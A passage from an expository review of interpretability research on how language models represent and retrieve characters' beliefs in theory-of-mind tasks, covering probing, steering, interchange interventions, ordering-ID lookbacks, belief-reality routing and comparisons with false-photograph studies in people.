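Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the belief representations aren't a by-product of spurious correlations. The shuffled labels don't establish this, because shuffling destroys every connection between the text and the labels, including spurious ones. Suppose the model has only learned to treat a statement about the original milk as right when the story contains "does not see". A probe could predict the real labels from the model's response to that phrase, and it would still fail on shuffled ones.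 A better control would use stories that convey what Noor missed without that phrase, for example by placing her in another room.

### Why decodable does not mean used

A probe may also detect information that the network computes and then ignores. To find out whether a model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change as well. Zhu and colleagues did this by adding to the output of selected attention heads while the model was answering:

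$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma_\theta\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction they took from a probe, $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Pushing activations this way is called steering. They tried a random direction, the direction that makes a statement look true according to Noor, and the direction that makes it look false in fact. They also trained a probe to sort recordings into the four rows of the table above, and took the direction for the last row, where the statement is true according to Noor but false in fact.

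The next table shows how accurately the models said what a character believes. "Both" is the share of stories for which a model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right.

| Direction added | Mistral: true belief | False belief | Both | DeepSeek: true belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
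| True for Noor | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| False in fact | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| True for Noor, false in fact | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Shifting Mistral's activations along the direction for Noor's belief alone barely changed its answers, although probes could read her belief from the same model with over 80% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the facts may have overwhelmed the one for her belief.

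The combined direction changed both models' answers but improved only Mistral overall. DeepSeek became more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones, and it got both versions of a story right no more often than with a random direction. It got exactly one version right in 61% of stories, up from 46%. We would expect this if DeepSeek more often gave the same answer whether or not Noor saw the swap.

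The combined direction may push a model towards answers that conflict with reality, which would explain the results for both models. Mistral started out strongly biased towards reality, so the push would have corrected that bias and let it use information it already had about Noor. DeepSeek was less biased, so the same push would mostly have replaced one kind of error with another. The activations clearly affect the answers, but they may contribute something more like a preference between two perspectives than a record of what Noor thinks.

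Bortoletto and colleagues got larger improvements from a different method. They took pairs of contrasting answers to the same story, averaged the differences in activations within the pairs, and added the result to the residual stream. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 went from 47% to 91% on both versions of the belief question. Accuracy rose on both true and false beliefs, so a bias toward one of them can't explain the gain. But the added vector didn't come from the probes, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the information the probes found. The vector might also help the model choose right answers in general.

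### Beliefs in videos

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to models that take in video. Its test, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos with accompanying text, in which two characters move between three rooms on a grid. In the false-belief version, a closed door keeps one character from seeing what the other does, while in the true-belief version the door stays open.

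GPT-4o got every first-order false-belief question right but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones, so it mostly answered as if the door were always closed. Twelve people answered almost every question correctly.

Li and colleagues found that probes could read whether a belief was correct from the character's perspective in many attention heads, from the middle layers onwards. They then steered two open models along the probes' directions. The share of first-order pairs with both versions right rose from 0.8% to 22.0% for LLaVA-Next-Video and from 23.6% to 31.2% for Qwen2-VL. Guessing each answer separately would give 25%, so steering made LLaVA-Next-Video less rigid but left it below that rate. The probes' training examples were also labelled wrong if they showed the wrong perspective, so the directions may partly reflect whether the video and text fit together.

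### When the decoder does the work

In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) looked for desires and intentions as well as beliefs, using dialogues in which people negotiate over food, water and firewood or try to persuade each other. They used a second copy of the same language model instead of training a simple probe. The first copy read the dialogue, and the researchers inserted its activations from one layer into the second copy. They then asked the second copy questions such as how much each speaker wanted the firewood.

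In the negotiations, Llama 3 answered at most about 41% of the questions about desires correctly this way, 28% about beliefs and 16% about intentions. Accuracy was highest in the first few layers and then declined, falling to 2% by layer 24 for the first speaker's desires. Li and colleagues conclude that models represent mental states mainly in their early layers, whereas Zhu and Bortoletto, using probes in separate studies, found characters' beliefs in the middle layers.

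The method may explain the disagreement. Activations from the first layers are still close to the words of the dialogue, and the second copy is a complete language model that can work out from those words what a speaker wants. Its accuracy with activations from the first layer was about the same as when a model read the dialogue. *Agentic Large Language Models* raises a similar concern about complex probes, which may compute the answer themselves instead of reading it from the model. The decline in later layers may mean only that the second copy can't interpret those activations.

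Li and colleagues use "steering" to mean training small adjustable components in the first copy's early layers until the second copy answers questions about mental states correctly, rather than adding a direction. After this training, Llama 3's accuracy at layer 24 on the first speaker's desires rose from 2% to 51%. Human judges also rated how well its negotiation replies took account of the other speaker's mental states, and the average rose from 0.17 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the same kind of components more widely through the model gave an average of only 0.31. This is evidence that better information in the early layers can improve what a model says. However, that information came partly from the labelled answers used in training, so the result doesn't show what the original model was doing.

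### Four conditions for calling a state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four conditions for treating something inside a model as a belief. They had the model's own beliefs about the world in mind, but the conditions can be adapted to the beliefs it attributes to a character:

- **Accuracy:** what researchers decode is mostly right in cases where the model should know the answer. For Noor, it should match what she would believe.
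- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs are consistent, and rewording a statement doesn't change them. If Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she shouldn't also believe that it doesn't.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding works across subjects, so a probe trained on stories about milk should also work on stories about marbles.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state to produce its answers, so changing the state changes them in the way a change of belief should.

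Each condition is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined other researchers' probes, which could tell true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy. When they added sentences containing "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes were detecting something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth.

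The probes for Noor's belief in the larger Llama 2 models are reasonably accurate, but coherence is a bigger problem. Bortoletto and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell when they put ten random tokens before the statement or specified that it referred to the end of the story, neither of which changes what Noor believes. Probes for the true state of the world stayed at about 95% accuracy or higher. In these models, wording therefore affects probes for a character's belief much more than probes for the facts, and any measure of how closely a model matches people would have to allow for this.

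The evidence is mixed on whether models represent beliefs the same way across tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that the attention heads that were best for predicting beliefs from what someone sees were often also good for predicting actions and for inferring beliefs from actions. Adding the direction from the first task to Mistral's activations raised the share of story pairs in which it got both versions right from 26% to 33% when predicting actions, and from 16% to 22% when inferring beliefs from actions. DeepSeek rose from 31% to 37% when predicting actions but stayed about the same when inferring beliefs. These tasks all use BigToM stories, which follow one template, so transfer between them is an easy test.

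Use is the hardest condition to establish. Steering shows that some directions affect answers, but changing the model's representation of Noor's belief should change what the model says she thinks and does without changing its answer about what is really in the pitcher. An increase in accuracy can't show this. Interchange interventions, which replace activations from one run with those from another, come closer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2026) uses them to trace how a model retrieves a character's belief.

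A probe may miss a model's belief tracking by reading the wrong part of its activations. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, told models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. They found that the models keep the two colours apart by how they route information when they reach the question, rather than by marking the stored colour as Anna's belief, so a probe that read only the stored colour would miss the distinction.

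Herrmann and Levinstein leave open what conditions a belief should meet as it changes over time, which is a large gap for a comparison with people. Zhu, Bortoletto and the GridToM researchers all read activations at the last token, after the model had seen the whole story and a statement to evaluate. Their probes therefore can't show whether the model kept a record of the character's belief as events happened or inferred it only on reaching the statement. To track how the belief changes, researchers would have to probe after each event. The belief decoded for Sally should stay the same when Anne moves the marble and change when a friend tells Sally about the move.

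## By what steps does a model work out what a character believes?

Prakash et al. used interchange interventions to trace how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about characters' beliefs in very simple stories. The model seems to label characters and objects by order of appearance, then use these labels to look up the answer when it reaches the question.

### Copying activations between two stories

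Prakash et al. wrote a set of stories called CausalToM. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt explains that characters have beliefs only about actions they perform or observe. In the basic version, neither sees what the other does. Bob believes the bottle contains beer, but if the model is asked what he believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown".

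An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, uses two runs of the model. Suppose the original story is about David, but the question asks what Bob believes the bottle contains. The story never mentions Bob, so the model answers "unknown". The counterfactual story has Bob in place of David, and the model answers "beer". The researchers then rerun the original, replacing the model's vector at one layer and word position with the corresponding vector from the counterfactual run. If the answer changes to "beer", the copied vector carried something about Bob that affects the answer. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the information travels.

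The map doesn't show what the information is. A vector at the end of the question might contain the word "beer", or only a reference to where that word occurs in the story. To tell these apart, researchers need a precise hypothesis about the model's procedure.

### Testing a proposed procedure

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network carries out a particular procedure. It has four steps:

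1. Write the procedure as a short program with named variables, such as "which drink is the answer".
2. Align each variable with some of the network's activations, for example the vector at the last token in a certain layer, or a few directions within that vector.
3. Run the program and the network on an original story, but give the variable the value it has in a counterfactual story, and replace the aligned activations with those from the same counterfactual story.
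4. Compare the two answers.

Let $H_{A \leftarrow c}(o)$ be the program's answer to the original story $o$ when variable $A$ takes its value from the counterfactual story $c$. Let $N_{A \leftarrow c}(o)$ be the network's answer after the matching change to its activations. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of $n$ story pairs on which they agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N_{A \leftarrow c_i}(o_i) = H_{A \leftarrow c_i}(o_i)\,\right]$$

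The term in brackets is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. If they match on 72 of 80 pairs, the accuracy is 90%.

How much a high score shows depends on the story pairs. If the program predicts on every pair that the answer will stay the same, a network that ignores the replaced activations will score 100%. Researchers therefore look for pairs on which the program predicts a new answer, preferably one that other procedures wouldn't produce. They also have to limit how flexible the alignment can be, since a flexible enough one can make almost any network fit almost any procedure.

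### Labels and lookbacks

The program Prakash et al. propose begins by giving each character, container and drink a label, called an ordering ID, that marks whether it came first or second.

| Label | Character | Container | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bob | bottle | beer |
| Second | Carla | cup | coffee |

The program stores each drink with the labels of its character and container. For example, if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the program turns it into "second character, second container", finds the drink stored with that pair, and retrieves the label "second drink". This step is called the binding lookback. In a second step, the answer lookback, the program uses that label to find the word "coffee".

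A question about Bob and the cup gives "first character, second container", which matches neither drink. The right answer is "unknown", but the published pseudocode has no step for this case, so it doesn't explain how the model produces that answer.

Both lookbacks work in the same way inside the network. Attention heads place one copy of a label, called the address, next to the information that the model may need later. They place another copy, the pointer, at a later position. A head then compares the pointer with the addresses and fetches the information stored next to the one that matches. To do this, it multiplies the vector at the later position $t$ by one matrix to get a query $q_t$, and the vector at each earlier position $s$ by another to get a key $k_s$. The attention that $t$ pays to $s$ is

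$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key. If the fraction is 4 for "coffee" and 1 for "beer", the head pays about twenty times as much attention to "coffee" ($e^3 \approx 20$).

Prakash et al. suggest that models learn to store labels next to each drink because they read the story without knowing what the question will be, and the labels prepare them for any of several questions. The model therefore does part of the computation while reading the story and the rest when it reaches the question.

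The next table shows where the researchers found each kind of information in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

| Information | Position | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the character and container | their names in the story | 20–34 |
| The same labels, together with the drink's label | the drink's name | 33–38 |
| Label of the right drink | last token of the prompt | 34–52 |
| The right drink itself | last token of the prompt | after 56 |

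The answer lookback thus takes place between layers 52 and 56.

One of the experiments behind the first row tests whether the pointer and the address come from the same source. The researchers swapped the vectors at the names of the characters and containers with those from a story that introduced them in the opposite order. The answer rarely changed. The procedure predicts this, because the swap alters both copies of each label and they still match. When the researchers also kept the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model switched to the other drink.

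### An answer that neither run gave

The most convincing experiment concerns the third row of the table. The original story is the one about beer and coffee, and when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". In the counterfactual story, the drinks are different and Carla acts first. She fills the cup with tea, Bob then fills the bottle with something else, and the answer to the same question is "tea".

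The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original run. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector contains the drink itself. But when they did it anywhere between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer".

The proposed procedure predicts the answer "beer" if the copied vector contains a reference to the first drink. The vector can't have supplied the word itself, because neither run had answered "beer" and the counterfactual story doesn't contain it. If the vector had contained "tea", the model would have said "tea". If it had contained a reference to Carla or the cup, the model would have looked up Carla's cup in the original story and said "coffee". Ordinary damage to the network would be unlikely to produce such a regular error.

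One weakness is that the original story has only two drinks, so anything that merely turned the model away from "coffee" could have led it to answer "beer". Prakash et al. partly address this by repeating the experiments on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. They found the same two lookbacks.

Order becomes a less reliable guide in longer texts, however. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. They then copied in the last-token vector from another prompt, which asked about Ann after a list in which she came second and loved pie. A model that uses position should now answer "jam", one that uses the name in the question should answer "ale", and one that uses a direct reference to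 the answer should answer "pie".

All nine models tested mixed these methods. In lists of twenty, they relied mainly on position at the beginning and end, but position explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. For one small model, a formula combining all three methods matched the probabilities of its answers with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone. Ordering labels may therefore be a good account of how models handle stories about Bob and Carla, but a poor one of how they handle a novel with twenty characters.

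### When one character can see another

Some CausalToM stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his. Bob should then believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash et al. propose that the model does this with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. The model creates a label for the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy at that sentence, and sends another to the words that follow. When the copies match, information about Carla reaches the question.

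To test this, the researchers paired a story in which one character can't see the other's actions with a story in which the character can. They then looked for swaps between the two stories that changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink.

| Vectors replaced | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Sentence about who can see whom | 10–23 |
| Question and answer prompt | after 31 |
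| Both | after 10 |

Between layers 24 and 31, the two replacements work only when made together. We would expect this if the model is matching a pointer with an address at that stage, because replacing only one of them would break the match.

It is less clear what the lookback fetches. Results from blocking attention to earlier sentences suggest that it fetches the label of the character being observed. But in a story with two characters, once Bob can see Carla he knows what is in every container, so a signal meaning "add what Carla knows" would have the same effect as one meaning "Bob knows everything". A story with three characters would separate these possibilities, but none of the models could answer visibility questions about three characters consistently enough to test.

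### Which stories and models the lookbacks cover

Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model already answered correctly, so the lookbacks describe only how the model succeeds. This excluded few stories for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which got 95% right without the sentences about visibility and 92% with them. But many smaller models fail often. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, got 72% right without those sentences and 31% with them. The researchers found the same lookbacks in the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

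CausalToM also contains no false beliefs. Nobody moves or replaces anything, so a character either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it. To study false beliefs, Prakash et al. used BigToM, the test with Noor and her pitcher of milk. They copied the last-token vector from an unrelated story, whose answer was "thrilling plot", into a run on Noor's story. At layers 33 to 51, this changed the answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk".

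A pointer to the first of two possibilities would explain this, since "thrilling plot" came first in its story and oat milk comes first in Noor's. But oat milk is also what the pitcher used to contain, so the pointer could mean "the original contents" instead of "the first one mentioned". The two differ in any story that describes the present before the past. The researchers call the BigToM evidence preliminary, and they found that the pointer occupies quite different directions in the two sets of stories. A tool for reading the label in one set might therefore not work in the other, even if the steps are the same.

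### Separating belief from fact

CausalToM asks only what characters believe, never what a container really holds. Steele and colleagues studied how models keep the two apart, using three kinds of short text:

- **Stated belief:** Anna believes the cup is blue.
- **Inferred belief:** Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model has to say what colour Carol thinks the cup is.
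- **Belief and fact:** Anna believes the cup is blue, but in reality it is red.

They swapped only a few directions within a vector. A search procedure had chosen these directions because swapping them changed the model's answer to the colour from the other run. They then tested whether directions chosen for one kind of question also worked for another. A transfer score of 1 means the directions worked as well on the new kind of question as on the kind they were chosen for, and 0 means they did no better than random directions.

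Directions chosen for stated beliefs also controlled inferred beliefs, and directions chosen for inferred beliefs controlled stated ones, with scores of 0.74 to 0.97 on base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Steele and colleagues call these shared directions a value slot, because they hold the colour whether the text states the belief or the model infers it. The directions transferred less evenly in the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 0.47 from stated to inferred beliefs and 0.89 the other way.

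Beliefs inferred from what a character saw reach the slot differently from beliefs the text states directly. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases. When the text stated a belief directly, adding a sentence about who saw what never changed Qwen's answer and changed Mistral-7B's in only 5% of cases.

The slot holds the colour without marking it as a belief or a fact. Directions chosen for questions about belief kept 89–95% of their usual strength on questions about reality. Directions chosen for questions about reality kept at least 85% on questions about belief, with the lowest figure in OLMo-2-7B.

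The separation happens instead at the last token of the question. When the text simply continues "The cup is", models usually give the real colour, red. The researchers took a few directions from a different text, about someone's belief about an object of another colour, and inserted them at this point. If that object was green, a model that copied its colour would say "green". The models always said "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup is. As in the beer experiment, the inserted activations therefore select a value that they don't contain.

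Steele and colleagues call these directions a router. A second router selects the real colour, and neither reproduced more than 28% of the other's effect. To check that the model uses the belief router in ordinary runs, the researchers removed it from OLMo-2-7B without inserting anything. The model's accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero, while removing random directions made almost no difference.

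### Does the ability depend on size?

Three models of about 3 billion parameters failed on stories like Carol's, but three models of 7 billion did not. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether the painter Carol saw acted first or last, so it was partly naming the last colour. Only the Qwen family had a model at both sizes.

Some of the change comes from how the researchers prompted the models. With four worked examples in the prompt, the 3B model still got 87% right but no longer depended on the order. The examples didn't help it keep Anna's belief apart from the real colour. On that task it learned a strategy that depended on word order, while the 7B model rose to 95%. Size therefore seems to matter more for keeping track of a belief and a conflicting fact at once than for working out a belief from what someone saw.

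### How the two accounts fit together

The studies mostly answer different questions. The lookbacks explain how a model finds the right character's belief about the right object, and the router explains how it chooses between that belief and the truth. They could be parts of one process, in which the router is a pointer meaning "the colour in Anna's belief" and the slot holds the colour that the pointer retrieves.

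A pointer also needs an address to match. A probe at the colour word in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. This information isn't in the slot, but it could be the address that the router matches. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, describe the lookback and the router as two stages of one mechanism. In their paper on belief, Steele and colleagues say more cautiously that the router may be close to the lookback's pointer, but that researchers still need to test the queries and keys that direct attention. If the two are the same, changing the router should turn the queries at the last token away from one colour word and towards the other. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind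 Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found a pointer-like signal that redirects attention in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but did not test whether it is this router.

The least complete part of both accounts is how the model gets from what a character sees to what the character believes. Steele and colleagues show, by changing the text, that the model takes this step, but they don't find the components responsible. Prakash et al. find the layers involved, but not exactly what information the visibility lookback retrieves.

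### Stories with more than one change

A belief transition needs at least one event after the character has formed a belief, and most of these texts don't have one. Steele and colleagues tried a simple version with GPT-4o mini. The text stated a character's belief about an object's colour, and then someone painted the object a different colour. If the character saw this happen, the model correctly gave the new colour 91% of the time. If not, it correctly kept the old one 84% of the time. However, the model's activations aren't public, and the researchers haven't repeated the test on an open model.

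Studies of how models track objects suggest what the steps might look like. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tests Gemma and Llama models on texts where, for example, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the text then says to swap the contents. The models kept the original pairings and applied the swap only when the question asked about a box, rather than updating their record of both boxes immediately. In one Gemma model, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the questions right, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

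Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found much the same with several changes in a row. They probed the last token of texts in which objects went into, out of and between seven boxes. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes detected whether an object was in the box the question was about with nearly 90% accuracy, but located objects among all the boxes less than 30% of the time. The model gathered the relevant information all at once, when the question made clear which box mattered, rather than working through the changes one by one in successive layers.

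If models treat beliefs this way, a probe for Sally's belief after each event may not find an updated one, even in a model that answers every question correctly. The model would have the information it needs but would not yet have combined it. People may sometimes wait until they're asked too, so this alone wouldn't show that the model reasons differently from them.

Tang and colleagues also found a shortcut that could lead a model to answer questions about beliefs incorrectly. When the text says to remove an object from a box, the model marks the object in a way that makes it a less likely answer in general, not just for that box. Suppose Anne takes the marble out of the basket while Sally is away, and the question is what Sally thinks is in the basket. The right answer is "the marble", but the same kind of mark would make the model less likely to give it.

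### Comparing the steps with people's

The lookbacks cover only the first link of the causal schema. Like a person, the model works out what a character believes from what the character saw, and it can keep that belief separate from the facts. When base models fail harder questions, such as what Anna thinks Ben believes, they tend to give the true colour, much as young children name the marble's real location.

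The model gets more help than a person usually would. The text in CausalToM explicitly includes the fact that Bob can observe Carla's actions, while someone watching the scene would have to work this out from where Bob is standing and which way he is facing. The visibility lookback starts only after the text has provided this information.

These experiments don't test desires or actions. Carla never wants the coffee, and the model is never asked what she will do next, so the results can't show whether it uses the belief it retrieves to predict her behaviour. A related experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a sorting rule under which blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Swapping the directions that control the colour the model reports always changed that colour, but never changed the recipient it named. In Falcon3-3B,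 the same kind of swap changed the recipient about half the time. This experiment wasn't about beliefs, but if belief works similarly, researchers could change the belief a model reports for Anna without changing its prediction of where she will go.

The procedures also treat belief as all or nothing. The proposed program returns one drink, but an observer who sees Anna walk to the study may become 79% confident that she thinks her keys are there. Models can have trouble even when the text states the uncertainty. Steele and colleagues tested models on texts saying that somebody "might believe" the cup was one colour but believed it was another. When asked what the person might believe and what the person believed, models often gave the second colour both times. Their accuracy on what the person might believe ranged from 4% to 62%.

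A model might represent degrees of belief that these experiments can't detect. Interchange intervention accuracy, as Prakash et al. use it, measures only how often the final answer matches the prediction, so it would miss a swap that raised the probability of "study" from 55% to 79%. Researchers could instead compare the full set of probabilities, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did with their lists. For degrees of belief, they would need a program that predicts how confident the observer should be.

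## Does the model use machinery specific to minds?

A photograph can go out of date, like a belief. If someone photographs Sally's marble in the basket and Anne then moves it to the box, the photograph still shows the basket. A reasoner could answer questions about Sally's belief and about the photograph the same way, by checking whether a record of the past still matches the present, without any idea of what a mind is. Psychologists have long used photographs to test whether people have machinery specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues made the same comparison in a language model and found that it uses many of the same attention heads for beliefs, photographs and even variables in computer code.

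### Photographs and the human brain

The psychologist Deborah Zaitchik introduced the false-photograph task in 1990. Typically developing children found it no easier than the false-belief task, according to Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2007) in *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*. In several later studies, however, autistic children did better with photographs than with beliefs, which suggested that their difficulty was specific to minds.

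In 2003, Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher used the comparison in brain imaging and found that the right temporoparietal junction, a region near the back of the brain where two lobes meet, responded more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. Later studies have found the same difference, including *Taking common ground into account*, which found it on both sides of the brain. According to *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), economic games and stories about moral intent also activate the region, so it doesn't respond only to stories about false beliefs.

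This comparison is fair only if the false-belief and false-photograph stories are equally hard. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011) tested this in *False belief vs. false photographs* with 15 adults and 24 stories of each kind. In one of the photograph stories, the wind blows an apple off its branch while the film is developing. The participants read the photograph stories more slowly and took longer to answer questions about them. They made the most mistakes when asked what the photograph showed, and these were the only questions that people with better working memory answered more accurately.

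Activity in the right temporoparietal junction falls when a task puts more load on working memory, even if the task has nothing to do with minds. Callejas and colleagues therefore suggest that the region may respond less to photograph stories because those stories are harder. They didn't scan their participants, so they haven't tested this explanation directly. The psychologist Jason Mitchell raised a related doubt in 2008, noting that a similar region also responds when people redirect their attention in nonsocial tasks.

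Josef Perner objected that the photographs in these tasks aren't false. Sally's belief about where the marble is now is wrong, but the photograph correctly shows where it was. Apperly and colleagues designed a version that avoids this problem. A woman photographs the inside of two boxes, a man swaps the boxes, and the participant then uses the photograph as a clue to where an object is now. In the matching belief task, the woman looks into the boxes, misses the swap and marks the wrong one. Participants don't know where the object is in either task, so their own knowledge can't interfere.

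Eleven people with brain injuries took both tests. Four passed both and seven failed both. Three of the seven, all with damage to the left temporoparietal junction, did well on control trials that required similar memory and self-control. These results give no sign of a process that handles only beliefs. But Apperly and colleagues point out that people might also use machinery for beliefs to understand photographs, in which case damaging it would impair performance on both tests.

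### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Sahin and colleagues mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner later moves it to Juniper Lane. The model has to say where Alice would go to find the truck, or where a photograph shows it. The code prompts ask for an item in list `b`, which the program made from list `a` before changing `a`.

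| | Record goes out of date | Record is up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice doesn't see the truck move | Alice sees the truck move |
| Photograph | The photographer takes it before the move | The photographer takes it after the move |
| Python | `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list | `b = a` gives the same list a second name |

The researchers call it divergence when a record keeps its old value after the world changes. They looked for heads that signal divergence by copying the output of one attention head at a time, at the last token, from one prompt to another. Suppose Alice misses a truck's move from Elm to Juniper in the first story, but sees it move from Juniper to Elm in the second. Asked where Alice thinks the truck is, the model should answer "Elm" in both. If a head signals that Alice's belief is out of date, copying its output from the first story into the second should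 push the model towards "Juniper", where the truck used to be. A head that carries only the answer should not have this effect, because both answers are the same.

They measured the push in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Let $m$ be the logit of the answer that the hypothesis predicts ("Juniper") minus the logit of the right answer ("Elm"). The causal mediation score of a head is

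$$s = m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}$$

If the logit for "Elm" is 3 higher than the logit for "Juniper" before the change and 1 higher after it, the score is (−1) − (−3) = 2. The head has moved the model towards "Juniper", though the answer is still "Elm".

The heads that signalled divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48. Using pairs of stories with different answers but the same divergence, the researchers found a largely separate group in layers 36 to 46 that fetches the answer. For pairs that differed in both, adding each head's scores from the two simpler cases predicted its score with a correlation of 0.98 across all 1,920 heads, so the two groups seem to do separate jobs.

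Divergence scores followed a similar pattern across the three domains. With negative scores set to zero, the correlation was 0.90 between belief and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between belief and photographs. If the heads responded mainly to the kind of story, belief and photographs should have been the most alike, but their correlation was the lowest.

Similar patterns could still carry different signals, so the researchers also tested whether directions from one domain could steer the model's answers in another. For each of 22 heads that signal divergence in belief stories, they calculated the difference in average output between up-to-date and outdated records. They then added these differences to the heads' outputs and measured how far the model moved towards the wrong answer, compared with adding random directions of the same size. On belief stories, directions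 from photographs moved it by 23.2 logits, directions from belief by 20.9, and directions from code by 15.6.

The next table gives each effect as a percentage of what the domain's own directions achieved.

| Prompts steered | Belief directions | Photograph directions | Code directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

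Directions from photographs worked on belief stories at least as well as the belief directions did, even though the researchers had calculated the belief directions from the same prompts they were steering. Transfer to photographs and code was weaker, so the three domains share part of the signal but probably not all of it.

### What the divergence signal does

The signal seems to affect which location later heads attend to. Sahin and colleagues computed the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories in the residual stream after layer 41. When they added this difference to the residual stream for true-belief stories, the answer-fetching heads attended more to the truck's old location than to its current one. Subtracting it for false-belief stories had the opposite effect.

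But this changed few of the model's answers. Accuracy on true-belief stories fell from 93% to 64%, compared with a fall to 86% with a random direction. On false-belief stories it fell from 97% to 94%, about the same as with a random direction. The model's preference still shifted in both kinds of story, and restoring the heads' original queries undid 58% of the shift in true-belief stories and 21% in false-belief ones. The signal therefore works partly by redirecting attention, but other routes also affect the answer.

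In the stories, the outdated answer is always the first place mentioned, so the effect of being outdated is confounded with the effect of position. The researchers separated the two by using code and varying where the answer appeared. They found that the outputs of the divergence heads depended much more on whether `b` was a copy than on position. Copying the heads' outputs between programs also had nearly its full effect when the answer was in the same position in both.

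They then asked about items that were the same in a list and its copy, and the divergence heads still distinguished the copy from the original. If beliefs work the same way, the signal may mean something like "Alice has missed something" rather than "Alice is wrong about the truck". A reasoner with only that signal would still need to work out which of her beliefs are affected by what she missed.

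In a second model, Gemma-2-27B-it, Sahin and colleagues again found that divergence heads were in earlier layers than answer-fetching heads, and that there was overlap between belief and photographs. They did the steering only in Qwen.

They also acknowledge that the belief prompts come from three story templates and involve only first-order beliefs, with one change per story. Their failure to find belief-specific circuits doesn't show that the model has none. Divergence scores were statistically reliable in 49 heads for beliefs and 19 for photographs. This difference could reflect extra machinery for beliefs, but the threshold for reliability was lower in the belief condition.

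A more important gap is that they copied heads' outputs only at the last token, by which point the model may already have worked out that Alice missed the move. That step has no close counterpart in the other domains, where the model has to identify when someone took a photograph or recognise a copying command. Lookback experiments suggest that the model does part of this work in earlier layers, at the words of the story, so machinery specific to minds, if the model has any, could be there.

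### Looking for theory-of-mind units

Other researchers have looked for parts of a model that matter especially for theory of mind. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a localiser from neuroscience, which is a pair of contrasting tasks used to identify a brain region by how differently it responds to them. They gave ten models ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories, and selected the 1% of units (single numbers in a layer's output) that responded most strongly to the belief stories relative to the photograph stories. They then set these units to zero and tested the models on ToMi.

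This did more harm than zeroing random units in only four of the ten models. The same method worked far more consistently for language, where zeroing the units that responded more strongly to sentences than to lists of invented words impaired language in every model. The results for the four models are also weaker than they look, because AlKhamissi and colleagues grouped models by whether they showed the effect and then reported its significance within the group.

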